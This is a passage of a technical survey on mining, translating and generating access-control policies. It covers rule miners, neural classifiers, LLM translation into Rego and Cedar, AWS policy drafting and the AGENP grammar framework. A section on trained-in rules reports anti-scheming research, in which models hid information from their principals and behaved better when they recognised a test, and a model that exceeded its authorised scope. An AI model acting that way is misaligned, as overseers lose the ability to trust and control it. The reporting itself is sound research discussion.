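Many miners build rules directly from logged permits. Xu and Stoller's algorithm takes one logged permit as a seed and writes a rule that fits it. It then loosens the rule to cover similar permits, and repeats this with new seeds until the rules cover the log. Finally, it merges and simplifies the rules. For the 20 database administrators, it might start with a rule that names one person, replace the name with "payroll team", and then either stop or loosen the rule further.

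*ABAC Lab* (2025), a platform for such research, describes the usual test. Researchers write a complete set of rules, use it to generate permissions or a log, and give the miner only this output. They then compare the mined policy with the original rules. This gives them a correct answer for every possible request, which a real organisation almost never has. However, it also guarantees that there is a tidy set of rules to find, while ten years of managers' decisions may not follow one.

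Nobi and colleagues tested two miners on 20% of each data set, which they had held back from training. Both miners wrongly permitted few requests. But an earlier algorithm by Xu and Stoller allowed at most 25% of the requests that should have been permitted, and Rhapsody, a miner designed for sparse logs, allowed between 20% and 85%, depending on the data set. The rules had overfitted the training data. The test was hard because Nobi and colleagues deliberately hid some of the attributes that determined access in several data sets, to imitate incomplete records. On the largest synthetic data set, Xu and Stoller's algorithm ran for a very long time without producing a policy.

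More and Sural asked two versions of Google's Gemini, a general-purpose language model, to infer access rules from tables of subjects and objects. They generated the tables from 20 hidden rules, with about 10% of the cells permitted. At 1,000 cells, every permit in the models' policies was correct, and the policies missed almost no legitimate access. At 4,000 cells, only 23% of Gemini Pro's permits were correct when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and 17% with a simpler prompt. With the simpler prompt, its policy permitted more than a thousand of the roughly 3,600 requests it should have refused. That policy was 64% accurate, while one that refused every request would have been about 90% accurate.

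The results were erratic as well as poor. At the same 4,000 cells, the smaller Gemini Flash got 99% of its permits right with step-by-step prompting, but at 5,000 cells it found only 15% of the legitimate permits. Newer models may do better, but administrators would still have trouble relying on a method this inconsistent, because without the hidden rules they could not easily tell a good run from a bad one.

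More and Sural suggest using a conventional algorithm to find correct rules and a language model to simplify them. Kumar and colleagues divide the work similarly in their system, LANTERN. A language model writes the code that reads an organisation's log files, and an improved version of the seed-based algorithm infers the rules. The language model then describes the rules in plain language for managers. Because the language model never chooses the rules, it can't invent a permission at the inference stage, although the algorithm can still generalise too far.

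Least-privilege mining looks for rules that permit little beyond what the log shows. Nobi and colleagues cite work by Sanders and others that applied this in a large organisation. Taken to the extreme, it overfits. Drozdov, Law and colleagues, in *Online Symbolic Learning of Policies for Explainable Security*, illustrate this with two allowed network requests from the same computer to the same server. The shortest rule would allow that computer to send any request anywhere. The strictest rules would also fix the source port, a number that typically changes with each connection, so they would refuse the next ordinary request. Their preferred rule fixes the computer, the server, the server's port and the type of request, but not the source port.

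### Symbolic online learning

Drozdov and colleagues built a system, OLAPH, that aims for this middle ground and updates its rules as new requests arrive. It first breaks each request into attributes and values and keeps the most informative attributes. A symbolic learner then searches for a set of rules that covers the allowed requests at the lowest total score. The score of a rule r with |r| attributes is

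score(r) = (|r| − m)²ᵏ + c, where m = ⌊(max + min) / (2(g + 1))⌋

Here max and min are the largest and smallest numbers of attributes in any logged request, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The ideal length of a rule is m, and longer or shorter rules score worse. The setting k controls how quickly the score worsens, and c adds a fixed penalty for each extra rule. An administrator explicitly chooses how general or specific the rules should be by setting g. If requests have between 6 and 10 attributes, the ideal length is 8 attributes when g = 0 and 4 when g = 1. With k = 1 and c = 1, a rule with four attributes scores 17 when g = 0 and 1 when g = 1.

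OLAPH also measures how much new requests differ from the ones it learned from. When the difference becomes unusual, it schedules a new round of learning and shows an administrator how the new policy differs from the old one.

In an evaluation on data from Cisco's servers, OLAPH learned from 1,000 records of normal behaviour and then had to find 5 anomalies among 1,846 records. It reached an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With only five anomalies, missing one lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points, so the result is less precise than it looks. The labels also came from another company's anomaly detector, so the test measured agreement with that product rather than with people's decisions.

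When Drozdov and colleagues trained it on a different kind of record from the kind it would later process, the AUC fell to 0.58 for a mild change and 0.5 for a major one. Updating it during operation raised both to about 0.8. The fixed rules failed because most of them did not apply to the new data.

### Neural networks that decide access directly

A neural network can decide access requests without using explicit rules. Nobi and colleagues call their approach deep learning based access control, or DLBAC. An organisation converts the information it already holds about users and resources, such as joining dates and departments, into numbers. The network trains on past decisions to estimate, for each action, the probability that it should be permitted. When a request arrives, the system looks up the user and the resource, runs the network, and allows the action if the probability exceeds a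 threshold.

Nobi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. If p is the probability that a permit is correct, then allowing the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)α and refusing it has an expected cost of pβ. Allowing is cheaper when

p > α / (α + β)

so a threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. If a wrong permit is ten times as costly, the threshold should be 10/11, or about 0.91, provided that the network's probabilities are accurate. Nobi and colleagues note that an organisation can adjust the threshold or the training weights, and that improving one error rate will probably worsen another.

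The researchers trained three versions of the network on 80% of each of ten data sets, two from Amazon and eight synthetic, and tested them on the rest. On most of the synthetic sets, the networks wrongly permitted fewer than 5% of the requests that should have been refused and correctly permitted more than 95% of those that should have been granted. The rule miners wrongly permitted similarly few requests but wrongly denied many more.

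The advantage was not clear in Amazon's data. One of the two Amazon datasets contains 32,769 decisions that people made by hand, which makes it the closest match to the learning problem here. About 93% of those decisions were grants, and the networks became biased towards granting, with a high rate of wrong permits. The other dataset includes users with identical recorded attributes but different permissions, so no function of those attributes could reproduce every decision. Nobi and colleagues argue that both datasets cover only a small part of Amazon's access control. That is a fair point, but it means the strong results come from data that the researchers generated from rules.

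### Readable rules and opaque classifiers

The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) reports an objection from earlier research that neural networks may be unsuitable for access control because people cannot interpret their decisions. An auditor can find out why a rule-based system lets a clerk open a file by reading a line of text, but a neural network makes that decision through a calculation over a huge number of learned weights.

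Nobi and colleagues tried two remedies. One estimates how much each attribute contributed to a decision. To test it, they took 4,581 refused requests and replaced their attribute values one at a time, starting with the most influential, using values from a request that the network had permitted. The network then permitted about 5% of the requests after one change and about a third after two. An administrator can use such a test to see what an edit to someone's record might do. It also suggests what an attacker who could edit those records might gain.

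The other remedy is to train a decision tree to imitate the network and then read rules off the tree. The tree only approximates the network, so its rules may not match the network's decision on a particular request. If the network wrongly permits one rare kind of request, the tree could easily omit that error.

A neural policy is also harder to change than written rules. An administrator who finds a bad rule can delete it and compare the old and new policies automatically, as with the to-do-list rules in Cedar. Changing a network means retraining it or adjusting its weights, and Nobi and colleagues warn that such adjustments can make it forget other things it had learned. They suggest running a network alongside existing access control for monitoring or auditing, rather than replacing that control immediately. A disagreement between the two would prompt someone to review the request but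 wouldn't give anyone access.

The rule "anyone with the database-administrator role" is easy to read, but it creates 17 unobserved grants. Readability helps because someone who knows the staff can see the problem and correct it. In one comparison by Drozdov and colleagues, OLAPH produced the same rule for a Cisco application as the company's experts had written, apart from the order of the conditions. Three Cisco engineers rated its summaries of policy changes 4.7 out of 5 on average for making newly allowed behaviour identifiable. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the engineers rated how clear the summaries were, not whether they could use them to catch a bad rule.

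### Drafting permissions from activity logs

IAM Access Analyzer, a product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers cloud customers a simple form of least-privilege mining. AWS announced the feature in April 2021 in *IAM Access Analyzer makes it easier to implement least privilege permissions*. According to the current documentation, *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator selects a user or role and a period of up to 90 days. Access Analyzer reads the activity log for that period, finds the services and actions that the user or role used, and drafts a policy template that covers them. The administrator reviews the draft, adds or removes permissions, and decides whether to put it into force by attaching it.

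As with McDaniel's "use it or lose it" rule, the draft can omit permissions for rare tasks. A draft based on activity from July to September will omit the permissions a finance program needs to close the annual accounts in January, so the reviewer has to remember to add them. AWS recommends the shortest possible period so that the draft is ready sooner, but a shorter period makes these omissions more likely.

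The draft leaves out some activity. The service does not identify individual actions for data events, such as those in Amazon's S3 file storage, and it omits the PassRole permission, which lets a user hand a role to an AWS service. For some services it reports only that someone used them, so the administrator has to fill in the actions. The service also reviews events in which AWS denied the action, so a reviewer should check whether the draft includes actions that a user tried but was not allowed to take.

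Where an action can be limited to particular resources, the template also contains a placeholder for them, which AWS recommends that the administrator replace with specific names. An administrator in a hurry could instead enter a wildcard that covers every resource, and a program that had read from one database could then read from all of them. Attaching the finished policy does not remove the broad permissions it was meant to replace, so the user keeps them until an administrator detaches the old policy.

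## Learning from policies written in ordinary language

Most organisations already have written access rules in staff handbooks, contracts and software requirements. These documents can state general rules that cover cases that have never come up, whereas an access log records only the requests people made. But people wrote them for readers who know what "the team" means in their own office and fill gaps without noticing.

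Systems learn from policies written in ordinary language in two ways. One is to translate each sentence into a rule that an enforcement point can apply. The other is to train a language model on the text until it follows the rules by itself. The policy is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and there may be no file of rules.

### Translating one sentence

Suppose a handbook says: "Managers may edit records for their team." Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe a pipeline that turns such sentences into Rego, the language of a widely used decision point called Open Policy Agent. It works in five steps:

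1. A language model decides whether the sentence states a policy, and replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for.
2. The model extracts six parts: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose.
3. Software compares the parts with a schema, a list of the names that the organisation's systems recognise.
4. The model writes code from the parts. If a compiler or a linter (a program that looks for suspicious code) finds errors, the model gets up to three rounds to fix them.
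5. The system generates test requests and runs them against the code.

For the handbook sentence, step 2 should return "allow", "manager", "edit" and "record", plus the condition that the record belongs to the manager's team. In Cedar, the finished rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"Edit",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.jobTitle == "Manager" &&
  resource.team == principal.team
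};
```

Suppose the model leaves out "for their team" in step 2, so the rule checks only the job title. If a company has 40 teams, each with one manager and 50 records, the correct rule permits 2,000 combinations of manager and record. The shorter rule permits 80,000, of which 78,000 should be denied, and nobody complains because no manager loses access.

The shorter rule compiles, and a linter would not flag it. It correctly allows a manager to edit a record from her own team and prevents a clerk from doing so. Only a test with a manager from a different team would expose the error. A test generator that works from the extracted parts is unlikely to write that test, because those parts don't mention the team.

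The schema can also cause a condition to be lost. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline lets the code use only fields that the schema declares, which keeps the model from inventing attributes. If the schema has no field for a record's team, the code cannot express a condition that depends on the team. The pipeline stops when it cannot identify an essential part of a rule, such as the subject, action or resource, but many rules have no condition, so a missing one does not look like an error.

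### Failures that compile

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy identify four failures, including dropped conditions, in rules that a model writes directly from a sentence. Compilation alone detects none of the four.

| Failure | Example sentence | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing deny rule | Interns may not delete files | Refuses by default, but never forbids interns anything |
| Dropped condition | Managers may edit records for their team | Lets every manager edit every record |
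| Subject too broad | The assigned nurse may read the chart | Lets every nurse read the chart |
| No default | Any rule that grants access | Gives no answer for requests the rule doesn't cover |

A rule that omits a condition or covers too broad a group grants unintended access immediately. A missing rule against interns deleting files may do no harm for months, because the system already denies them access by default. If someone later lets all staff delete files, the interns can too. The effect of a missing default depends on how the enforcement point treats an undefined answer.

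Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy compared the pipeline with a single prompt to the same model, Anthropic's Claude, on 372 sentences from a public data set. The pipeline produced correct code for 50.3% of the sentences (about 187) and the single prompt for 15.3% (57). Most of the difference comes from sentences for which the single prompt produced no code. On the 77 sentences for which it did produce code, the pipeline got 70 right and the single prompt 57.

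The results on conditions come from the same 77 sentences. The single prompt omitted ownership conditions (such as "their own records") in three of five sentences (60%) and status conditions (such as "pending") in four of nine (44%), while the pipeline omitted none. The pipeline's advantage is believable, but its size is uncertain, because one more error among the ownership sentences would have moved that rate by 20 points. The paper also claims that the pipeline reduced its measured security failures to zero, but the paper's table shows a correct deny rule in only seven of eight cases.

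The pipeline catches these omissions because separate software searches the original sentence for wording about ownership or status and reports an error if the code has no matching condition. The phrase "for their team" doesn't clearly fit either category. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to add checks for times of day, role hierarchies and purposes, but each check will cover only wording that somebody thought of.

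"Correct" in this study means that the code compiled, satisfied the linter and passed its tests. The tests come from the same extracted parts as the code, so an error in extraction can make both wrong in the same way. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure does not show that a rule matches what its author meant, and propose having a different model or a person write the tests.

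### RAGent and its successors

Older translation systems would have lost the team condition because they extracted only subjects, actions and resources. *RAGent* (Jayasundara, Archchilage and Russello, 2024) also extracts conditions and purposes. It uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and gives it the names in the organisation's records that best match each sentence. The search compares meanings, so "graduate teaching assistant" can match a role recorded as "GTA". The software then replaces each part of the generated rule with the closest recognised name. This ensures that the rule always refers to something that exists, but if the right name is missing from the records, the software substitutes a wrong one.

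Jayasundara and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. On real documents, RAGent scored 87.9% for finding the sentences that state a policy and 78.3% for generating complete rules. The score for generating rules ranged from 69.4% to 85.3% across sets of documents, and was 80.6% on a mixed set that included synthetic sentences.

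RAGent also has a verifier that labels each generated rule as correct or as having one of 11 kinds of error, such as a missing condition. It recognised faulty rules with an F1 score of 99%, but the researchers had made those faulty rules by randomly altering correct ones. When the generator used the verifier's feedback to revise its own rules, the score for complete rules rose only from 77.9% to 80.6%. Either the verifier missed many of the generator's own mistakes or the generator couldn't repair them.

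Papers on later systems report higher figures on much the same material. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used an open model on one local server to produce rules from 714 sentences, and the rules were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences. The sentences came from requirements for a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system. RAGent's tests used documents for the same three systems.

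This score isn't comparable with RAGent's. The researchers judged faithfulness themselves, with help from a language model, though they hid which system had produced each rule. They also counted a rule as faithful if it had only a "minor problem", such as a name that is too general, which in a security policy can wrongly permit access. Only 77.0% of the outputs had no problem. The score was 44.5% by the older standard of matching one annotator's rules exactly, but that standard is too harsh, since two people can write the same rule with different names.

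### Precise wording

A person can make translation easier by writing more precisely. The experiment on Amazon cloud policies mentioned earlier, in which loose descriptions led to overly broad rules, comes from *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025). A software engineer described each of 47 policies, 40 of them from user forums, in two ways. One description was ordinary prose, such as "Requests by Alice to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed." The other used a fixed form, such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/". GPT-4 produced a more precise policy from the fixed form in most cases.

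The fixed form works because the engineer has already decided what the sentence means. An engineer who can write "ALLOW manager EDIT record WHERE record.team = manager.team" has done the hardest part of the translation, and a conventional program could do the rest.

Vatsa and colleagues also had GPT-4 write policies from 100 lists of specific requests to allow or refuse. The policies decided 83.82% of the listed requests correctly on average. Each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow and only 5 to 20 to refuse. If the lists averaged the middle of those ranges, a policy that allowed everything would have scored higher, at about 88%.

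### Checking what a rule means

A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can compare two policies over all possible requests. Let G be the generated policy and R a reference policy known to be correct. The solver looks for a request in each of these sets:

G ∧ ¬R (allowed by the generated policy only)

R ∧ ¬G (allowed by the reference only)

Two policies are equivalent if neither allows a request that the other denies. When the generated rule omits the handbook rule's team condition, the solver finds a request that only the generated rule allows, such as a sales manager editing an engineering record. It finds none that only the original allows, so the generated rule is strictly more permissive. In the test with loose descriptions, most generated policies allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied others that the originals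 allowed.

The solver needs R, however, and an organisation that had a correct formal policy would not need a translation. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, therefore build a reference out of small pieces. A language model proposes each piece, for example "the record's team is the manager's team", and a reviewer approves or rejects it next to its source sentence. The reviewer can be a person or another model. From the approved pieces, the software calculates a floor F, which contains requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling C, which contains the most it may allow. For one kind of request, such as managers editing records, the finished policy P must satisfy

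F ⊆ P ⊆ C

If P exceeds the ceiling, the solver returns a specific request that shows the error, and the model is told to tighten the policy. The model cannot change F or C while writing.

The method also reveals questions that the sentence leaves open. The handbook allows managers to edit their team's records, but it doesn't specify whether anyone else may. If the text leaves unclear whether a list is complete, the system prompts the reviewer to clarify. If the schema has no field for a record's team, the system proposes one for approval.

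A reviewer can still approve the wrong meaning. Vatsa and colleagues use the sentence "Band members may download any track." If "band member" becomes a role, the members of any band can download the album. The intended rule looks up the album, then its band, then that band's members. If the reviewer approves the role, no later check can detect the mistake, because every check uses the approved vocabulary. The handbook sentence is similarly ambiguous, since `principal.team` might record the team a manager leads or the management team she belongs to.

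In 200 test cases, AutoCedar's policies were equivalent to the reference policy 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly. AutoCedar returns a policy only after every check has succeeded, and it finished 197. Nineteen of those still differed from the reference, presumably because the approved target was wrong or didn't determine the outcome of some requests. The test was also fairly favorable to both methods, because the researchers built the formal rules first and had a language model put them into ordinary language. The resulting text was likely to contain the information needed, which real handbooks often lack.

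Habib and colleagues check each rule's meaning without a reference policy. Their software translates the rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call compares that sentence with the original. The comparison should catch a rule that reads "Managers may edit records" when the original reads "Managers may edit records for their team". Checks on a policy's structure rarely find such errors. When researchers planted 120 rules that named too broad a resource, such checks in an earlier system caught 11 (9.2%).

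On the system's own output, the English comparison and a few simple rule checks flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review, or about 75 of 714. These included 26 of the 31 sentences with errors, so a reviewer who recognised every error he was shown would still miss five. Most of the 31 errors would not have granted extra access. In 18 of them, the system recorded a permission or duty as only a relationship between two things, so a user might lose access, and in four it dropped a condition.

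A rule can also lose its condition after it has been translated correctly. Habib and colleagues load their rules into the Policy Machine, an access-control program from the US standards agency NIST, which cannot check conditions. The ordinary export keeps each condition as a comment and grants the permission whether or not the condition is met, which made 98 of 715 permissions too broad. A stricter export leaves those permissions out and lists them for the application to check. The researchers recommend the stricter export, with which a forgotten check wrongly denies access instead of wrongly granting it.

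### When nobody wrote the policy down

Often no handbook states the policy to be translated. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from a program's source code, comments and documentation about what its developers intended. In one bookshop application, the documentation says that publishers may view their own books but doesn't define "own". The code defines it by storing the publisher's username as each book's owner. A comment elsewhere adds an exception for one named publisher.

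Mostofa and colleagues tested the system on 228 public software projects. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of its policies were valid code. Another model then used the same evidence to write test requests, each with an expected answer. The policies gave that answer in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests in OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects, but in 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Most OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Even recent models still have difficulty with rules that have many qualifiers.

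Two people checked 390 of the tests and judged between 91.5% and 96.9% correct, depending on the language. The tests are therefore reasonable, but they can miss errors in the policy because both models can misread misleading evidence in the same way. When the code contradicts the documentation, the system follows the code, so an old bug can become a rule in the policy. The procedure also re-examines any test that disagrees with the policy, which may raise the agreement if the model changes its answers too readily.

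In a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let one named user view an album. The generated policy, which passed all 16 tests, let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues describe this as extending access to the intended population, and the album's name, DoePublicPhotos, somewhat supports this. But the generated policy still expands access, and passing the tests doesn't show that the owner wanted that.

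### Training a model on the rules

In the second way of learning, people write principles, and a model uses them to judge its own answers and produce training data. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Their principles concerned harmful content, not access to files, but the same two-stage procedure could teach a model to respect permissions.

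In the first stage, a model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then receives one of 16 written principles, criticises its answer against that principle, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produces two answers to each request, and a model judges which fits a principle better. The researchers use these judgements to train a scoring model, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well.

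People still labelled answers for helpfulness, but the model labelled them for harmlessness, so developers could change the principles without collecting thousands of new human labels. However, if the model misinterpreted a principle, the error could enter the training data, and repeated rounds can compound such errors. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made the model preachy and formulaic, even though no principle required this.

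In Constitutional AI, the model being trained sees examples of good answers and need not learn the principles' text. Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of a written safety specification. It reasons about which rules apply and then answers.
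2. A second model, which also has the specification, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
3. They remove the specification from the request and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the rules itself.
4. Reinforcement learning gives further practice, again with a grader that can see the specification.

For the handbook sentence, the model would learn to reason "this record belongs to another team, so I should refuse" without the handbook in its prompt. Guan and colleagues reported that their models resisted more attempts to trick them than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests.

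### How well trained-in rules hold

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for. Across 26 evaluations, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The improvement carried over to situations unlike those in training. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work. Even at 0.4%, a model would take 4,000 covert actions in a million comparable situations.

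A rule about permissions faces the same difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). "Do only what you are authorised to do" is easy to write, but when a model breaks this rule, the failure alone doesn't show whether training taught the rule badly or the model misjudged what its user had authorised. A company can withhold such a model, but it can't correct the model by deleting a faulty line.

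### Principles that models write

Models can also help write the principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model suggests principles that could explain each choice. The software groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best as a short constitution. This is policy mining with sentences in place of formal rules. Its weakness, as in the case of the 20 database administrators, is that several different principles can explain the same choices. If people preferred answers that were both longer and more accurate, it may be impossible to tell from the choices alone which quality they cared about.

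Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges feedback from several Claude models on its drafts. Anthropic still decided what the document would say, so in the earlier table's terms, the models proposed rules and people adopted them. A model that could adopt its own revisions and then train on them would be changing its own limits.

### Inspection, correction and unforeseen cases

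Like the neural networks that decide access requests directly, a model trained on principles is harder to inspect and correct than written rules. Its constitution is easy to read, but it shows only what people wanted the model to learn. To find out what the model actually learned, people have to test it request by request. Developers can avoid retraining by putting an urgent correction in the model's prompt, but the model may not follow it reliably.

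A trained model can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. If a manager falls ill and her deputy needs to correct a record before payday, the translated rule blocks the edit because the deputy's job title isn't "Manager", and someone has to grant an exception. A trained model might allow the edit because a deputy stands in for a manager. But it might also allow an edit because of an email from someone who falsely claims to be the deputy.

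Written principles don't settle every such case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between competing values, and the models' responses differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Where written principles conflict or don't cover the case, the model has to choose, and its developers may not learn what it chooses until someone makes such a request. A translated policy with default deny blocks any request its rules don't allow, so both the deputy and the impostor have to wait.

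## Generating new policies within limits set by people

Software can also handle unforeseen cases by writing new rules as circumstances change, provided the rules fit a form and conditions that people set in advance. The most fully specified design of this kind is AGENP, the "ASGrammar-based GENerative Policy" framework. Researchers from IBM, Purdue University, Imperial College London and elsewhere developed it in 2018 and 2019, building on the 2017 proposal that military devices generate their own access rules. *AGENP* (Calo et al., 2019) describes the framework's aim as a system that adapts to unexpected changes with minimal human intervention.

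Each device receives a grammar that defines the rules it can write, and logical conditions that determine which of those rules are acceptable in the current situation. It can then learn more conditions from examples.

### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar is a set of instructions for building sentences. It consists of finished words, placeholders, a starting placeholder, and production rules that replace a placeholder with words or other placeholders. Suppose a surveillance drone uses this grammar to write rules about requests from a partner country:

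```
policy → "permit partner to" action "video"
action → "view"
action → "copy"
action → "delete"
```

The drone starts with `policy` and keeps replacing placeholders until only words remain. It can write exactly three policies, such as "permit partner to view video". It can't write one that lets strangers view the video, because no sequence of replacements produces that sentence.

The replacements form a parse tree. For "permit partner to copy video", `policy` is at the top, with three branches below it for the phrase "permit partner to", the action and the word "video". The action branch leads to "copy".

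A grammar for a real policy language is much larger but works the same way. It guarantees that a policy is well formed, but not that it is sensible. "Context-free" means that a placeholder can take any of its replacements, whatever surrounds it, so the drone's grammar can't allow copying over a secure link while ruling it out over an open one.

### Answer set programming

AGENP states such conditions in answer set programming, a logic language in which people describe what a solution must look like and a solver searches for one. Here is a program with two lines:

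```
trusted.
may_view :- trusted, not expired.
```

The first line is a fact. The second is a rule, with its conclusion to the left of ":-" and its conditions to the right. A trusted partner may view the video unless something in the program shows that the partner's access has expired. The program has one answer set, {trusted, may_view}, which contains exactly what follows from the program. Adding the fact `expired` changes the answer set to {trusted, expired}, so new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

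*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) formally defines an answer set of a program as a set I that is the minimal model of the program's reduct. To form the reduct, the solver deletes every rule that has a condition "not x" for some x in I, and then deletes all remaining "not" conditions. The minimal model is the smallest set of statements that satisfies the reduct. For I = {trusted, may_view}, the second line becomes `may_view :- trusted`. The smallest set that satisfies both lines is I itself, so I is an answer set.

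A constraint is a rule without a conclusion. It eliminates any answer set in which all its conditions hold:

```
:- may_view, open_link.
```

If the original program also contains the fact `open_link`, this constraint leaves it with no answer set. AGENP uses that result to reject policies.

### Answer set grammars

An answer set grammar attaches a small answer set program to each production rule. Law, Russo and colleagues (2019), in *Representing and Learning Grammars in Answer Set Programming*, introduced the idea. The drone's grammar could become:

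```
policy → "permit partner to" action "video"
         { :- act(copy)@2, link(open). }
action → "view"      { act(view). }
action → "copy"      { act(copy). }
action → "delete"    { act(delete). }
```

The marker `@2` refers to the second branch of the parse tree, which contains the action. The context is a further set of facts, here either `link(secure)` or `link(open)`, which the software adds to every production rule.

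To check a policy, the software collects the programs from the production rules in the policy's parse tree, adds the context and runs the solver. L(G(C)) is the set of policies that grammar G can generate in context C. A policy s belongs to L(G(C)) if at least one of its parse trees gives a program that has an answer set.

When the link is open, the program for the policy "permit partner to copy video" contains both `act(copy)` and `link(open)`. The constraint eliminates the only possible answer set, so the drone cannot generate this policy. The constraint has no effect on a secure link, so the drone can generate the policy there.

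### Learning the conditions

Officers may be able to judge particular policies without being able to state the general condition. AGENP can learn that condition from their judgements. The learner receives an initial grammar G, a set S of candidate rules that it may add, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. Each example pairs a policy s with a context C. The task is to find a set of rules H ⊆ S such that

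s ∈ L(G(C) : H) for every ⟨s, C⟩ in E⁺

s ∉ L(G(C) : H) for every ⟨s, C⟩ in E⁻

where "G(C) : H" means the grammar with the context and the learned rules added. Every positive example must be possible to generate, and every negative one impossible. Bertino and colleagues don't let the learner change the production rules, because the form of the policy language is already known. They give the search to ILASP, a program that learns answer set programs from examples.

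Suppose the drone's grammar starts without its constraint, and officers have judged five of the six combinations of policy and context:

| Policy | Secure link | Open link |
|---|---|---|
| permit partner to view video | acceptable | acceptable |
| permit partner to copy video | acceptable | unacceptable |
| permit partner to delete video | unacceptable | no judgement |

The learner may add any of five constraints to the first production rule:

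| | Candidate rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | `:- act(copy)@2.` | no copying |
| B | `:- link(open).` | nothing on an open link |
| C | `:- act(copy)@2, link(open).` | no copying on an open link |
| D | `:- act(delete)@2.` | no deletion |
| E | `:- act(delete)@2, link(secure).` | no deletion on a secure link |

The officers accept copying on a secure link, which rule A would prevent, and viewing on an open link, which B would prevent. The learner therefore has to leave out A and B. It needs C to exclude copying on an open link, and D or E to exclude deletion on a secure one. Of the 32 possible subsets, three fit all the examples: C with D, C with E, and C with both. If the learner chose C and E, the drone could let the partner delete video over an open link. A learner that prefers short rules would choose C and D, which would prevent that deletion.

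With the 20 database administrators, a preference for short rules gave too many people access. Here the same preference makes the policy more cautious, because removing a condition from a prohibition makes the prohibition broader. But the shortest solution is to add nothing, so if no officer had judged deletion, the learner would not add D or E, and the drone could let the partner delete video on any link. An answer set grammar initially accepts everything it can generate, so a forgotten prohibition can lead to a wrong permit. A prohibition this important belongs in the initial grammar, where it doesn't depend on anybody supplying the right example.

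People also need to be careful about which rules they let the learner add. A learned constraint can only remove policies, but AGENP can also learn rules that have conclusions. Suppose people write `:- act(copy)@2, not cleared.`, which prohibits copying unless the situation is cleared. If the learner then adds `cleared :- link(secure).`, the original constraint remains, but a learned rule now determines when it applies. People can prevent this by excluding from S any rule that concludes `cleared`. The list of candidate rules is therefore part of the fixed limits, although it may look like a technical setting.

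The learning task also assumes that the examples never contradict each other. If one officer accepts copying on an open link and another rejects it in the same context, no set of rules satisfies both. Bertino and colleagues suggest giving examples different weights, which would let the learner ignore a doubtful one. Someone would then have to decide which officer's judgement counts for more.

### From refinement to adaptation

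AGENP puts this learner into a cycle that runs while the device is working:

1. **Refinement.** A management system sends the device a grammar, goals and constraints. The refinement component combines these with the current context, learns any further conditions and generates a set of policies. A checking component looks for poor quality and violations.
2. **Decision and enforcement.** The decision point and the enforcement point handle requests in the usual way, using the generated policies.
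3. **Monitoring.** The software records its decisions, the resulting actions and their effects on the system.
4. **Adaptation.** If the system isn't meeting its goals, or the context has changed, the adaptation component uses this record and any new examples to learn an updated grammar. The cycle then returns to refinement.

People supply the grammar, goals and constraints in the first step. They also have to define the candidate rules and judge the examples. The cycle does not require anyone to approve a generated policy before the device uses it, so AGENP adopts rules on its own within fixed limits.

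The goals people set affect which mistakes the device corrects. Suppose the drone's only goal is to deliver video to partners within one minute. If a policy is so strict that video arrives late, the drone misses its goal and adapts, but it still meets the goal when a policy lets the wrong partner see the video. Unless people add a goal or constraint that detects improper disclosure, monitoring will mostly lead the device to correct wrong denials, which are also the mistakes human administrators hear about.

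### Sharing policies between devices

A device in an unfamiliar situation may be able to use a policy that another device has already learned. AGENP connects to CASWiki, a previously proposed shared knowledge base to which vehicles and other devices contribute policies. If one drone learns not to let partners copy video over an open link, it can publish that rule, and a second drone can adopt it without collecting its own examples. Before the second drone adopts the rule, its checking component tests the rule for quality and for conflicts with local conditions.

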